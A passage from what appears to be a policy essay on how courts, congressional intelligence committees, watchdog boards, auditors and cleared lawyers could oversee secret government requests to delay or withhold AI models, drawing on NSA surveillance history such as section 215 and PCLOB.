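Courts may also act too slowly to help. Even Xiaomi and WuXi waited about two months for their injunctions. An emergency ban on a model could end sooner than that, which might make the case moot, and the developer might already have lost its lead over competitors. But if a model can break into hospitals or power stations, officials may have only days to respond, so requiring a full hearing first would sometimes be reckless. A better rule would let them act at once and require a prompt hearing afterwards.

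### How Congress could oversee secret decisions

Congress could require officials to tell its intelligence committees within a few days whenever they ask a developer to delay a model or withhold a discovery. Committee members have access to classified information, and their staff can investigate without alerting an enemy. But a member who learns a secret may not be able to make it public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew the answer was false but couldn't reveal the classified programme that proved it.

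The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say there. Senator Mike Gravel used this protection in 1971 to read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing. Few members are likely to copy him, because their colleagues can still punish them. The Senate's rules also let its intelligence committee start a process for publishing classified information over the president's objection. This would be safer, but it needs a majority willing to confront the president.

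Inspectors and watchdog boards can investigate for longer and in more detail than a busy senator. PCLOB gave the public its clearest account of the phone programme, though only after Snowden had revealed it. These bodies also depend on the president not interfering. In January 2025 Trump removed PCLOB's three Democratic members, leaving it too few members to act officially. Congress could try to protect a board that only investigates and reports on AI, since *Slaughter* left some room for this.

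Six AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors by December 31 (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), and these auditors could also help. If they report only to the companies and the White House, more people will know about a problem, but none of them will be an independent check. Congress could give the auditors a legal right to take serious concerns to its committees.

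Another option is to have an independent lawyer argue against the government in secret proceedings. Lawyers with security clearances already do this in the surveillance court, where they can challenge the government's claims without making them public. A similar lawyer could argue against an order to withhold an AI model or discovery, on behalf of people who don't know about it. This would work only if officials had to go to a judge, and at present they can simply ask the company to withhold the model or discovery.

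Expiry dates force officials to justify a power again, and section 215's expiry in June 2015 gave reformers in Congress a deadline. But Congress had renewed the section in 2010 and 2011, when few members understood how the NSA was using it. In 2011 the House intelligence committee didn't pass the government's classified explanation on to the rest of the House. For AI, Congress could make each secret request lapse after 90 days unless a judge renewed it, and require officials to publish the number of requests in force, though not their contents.
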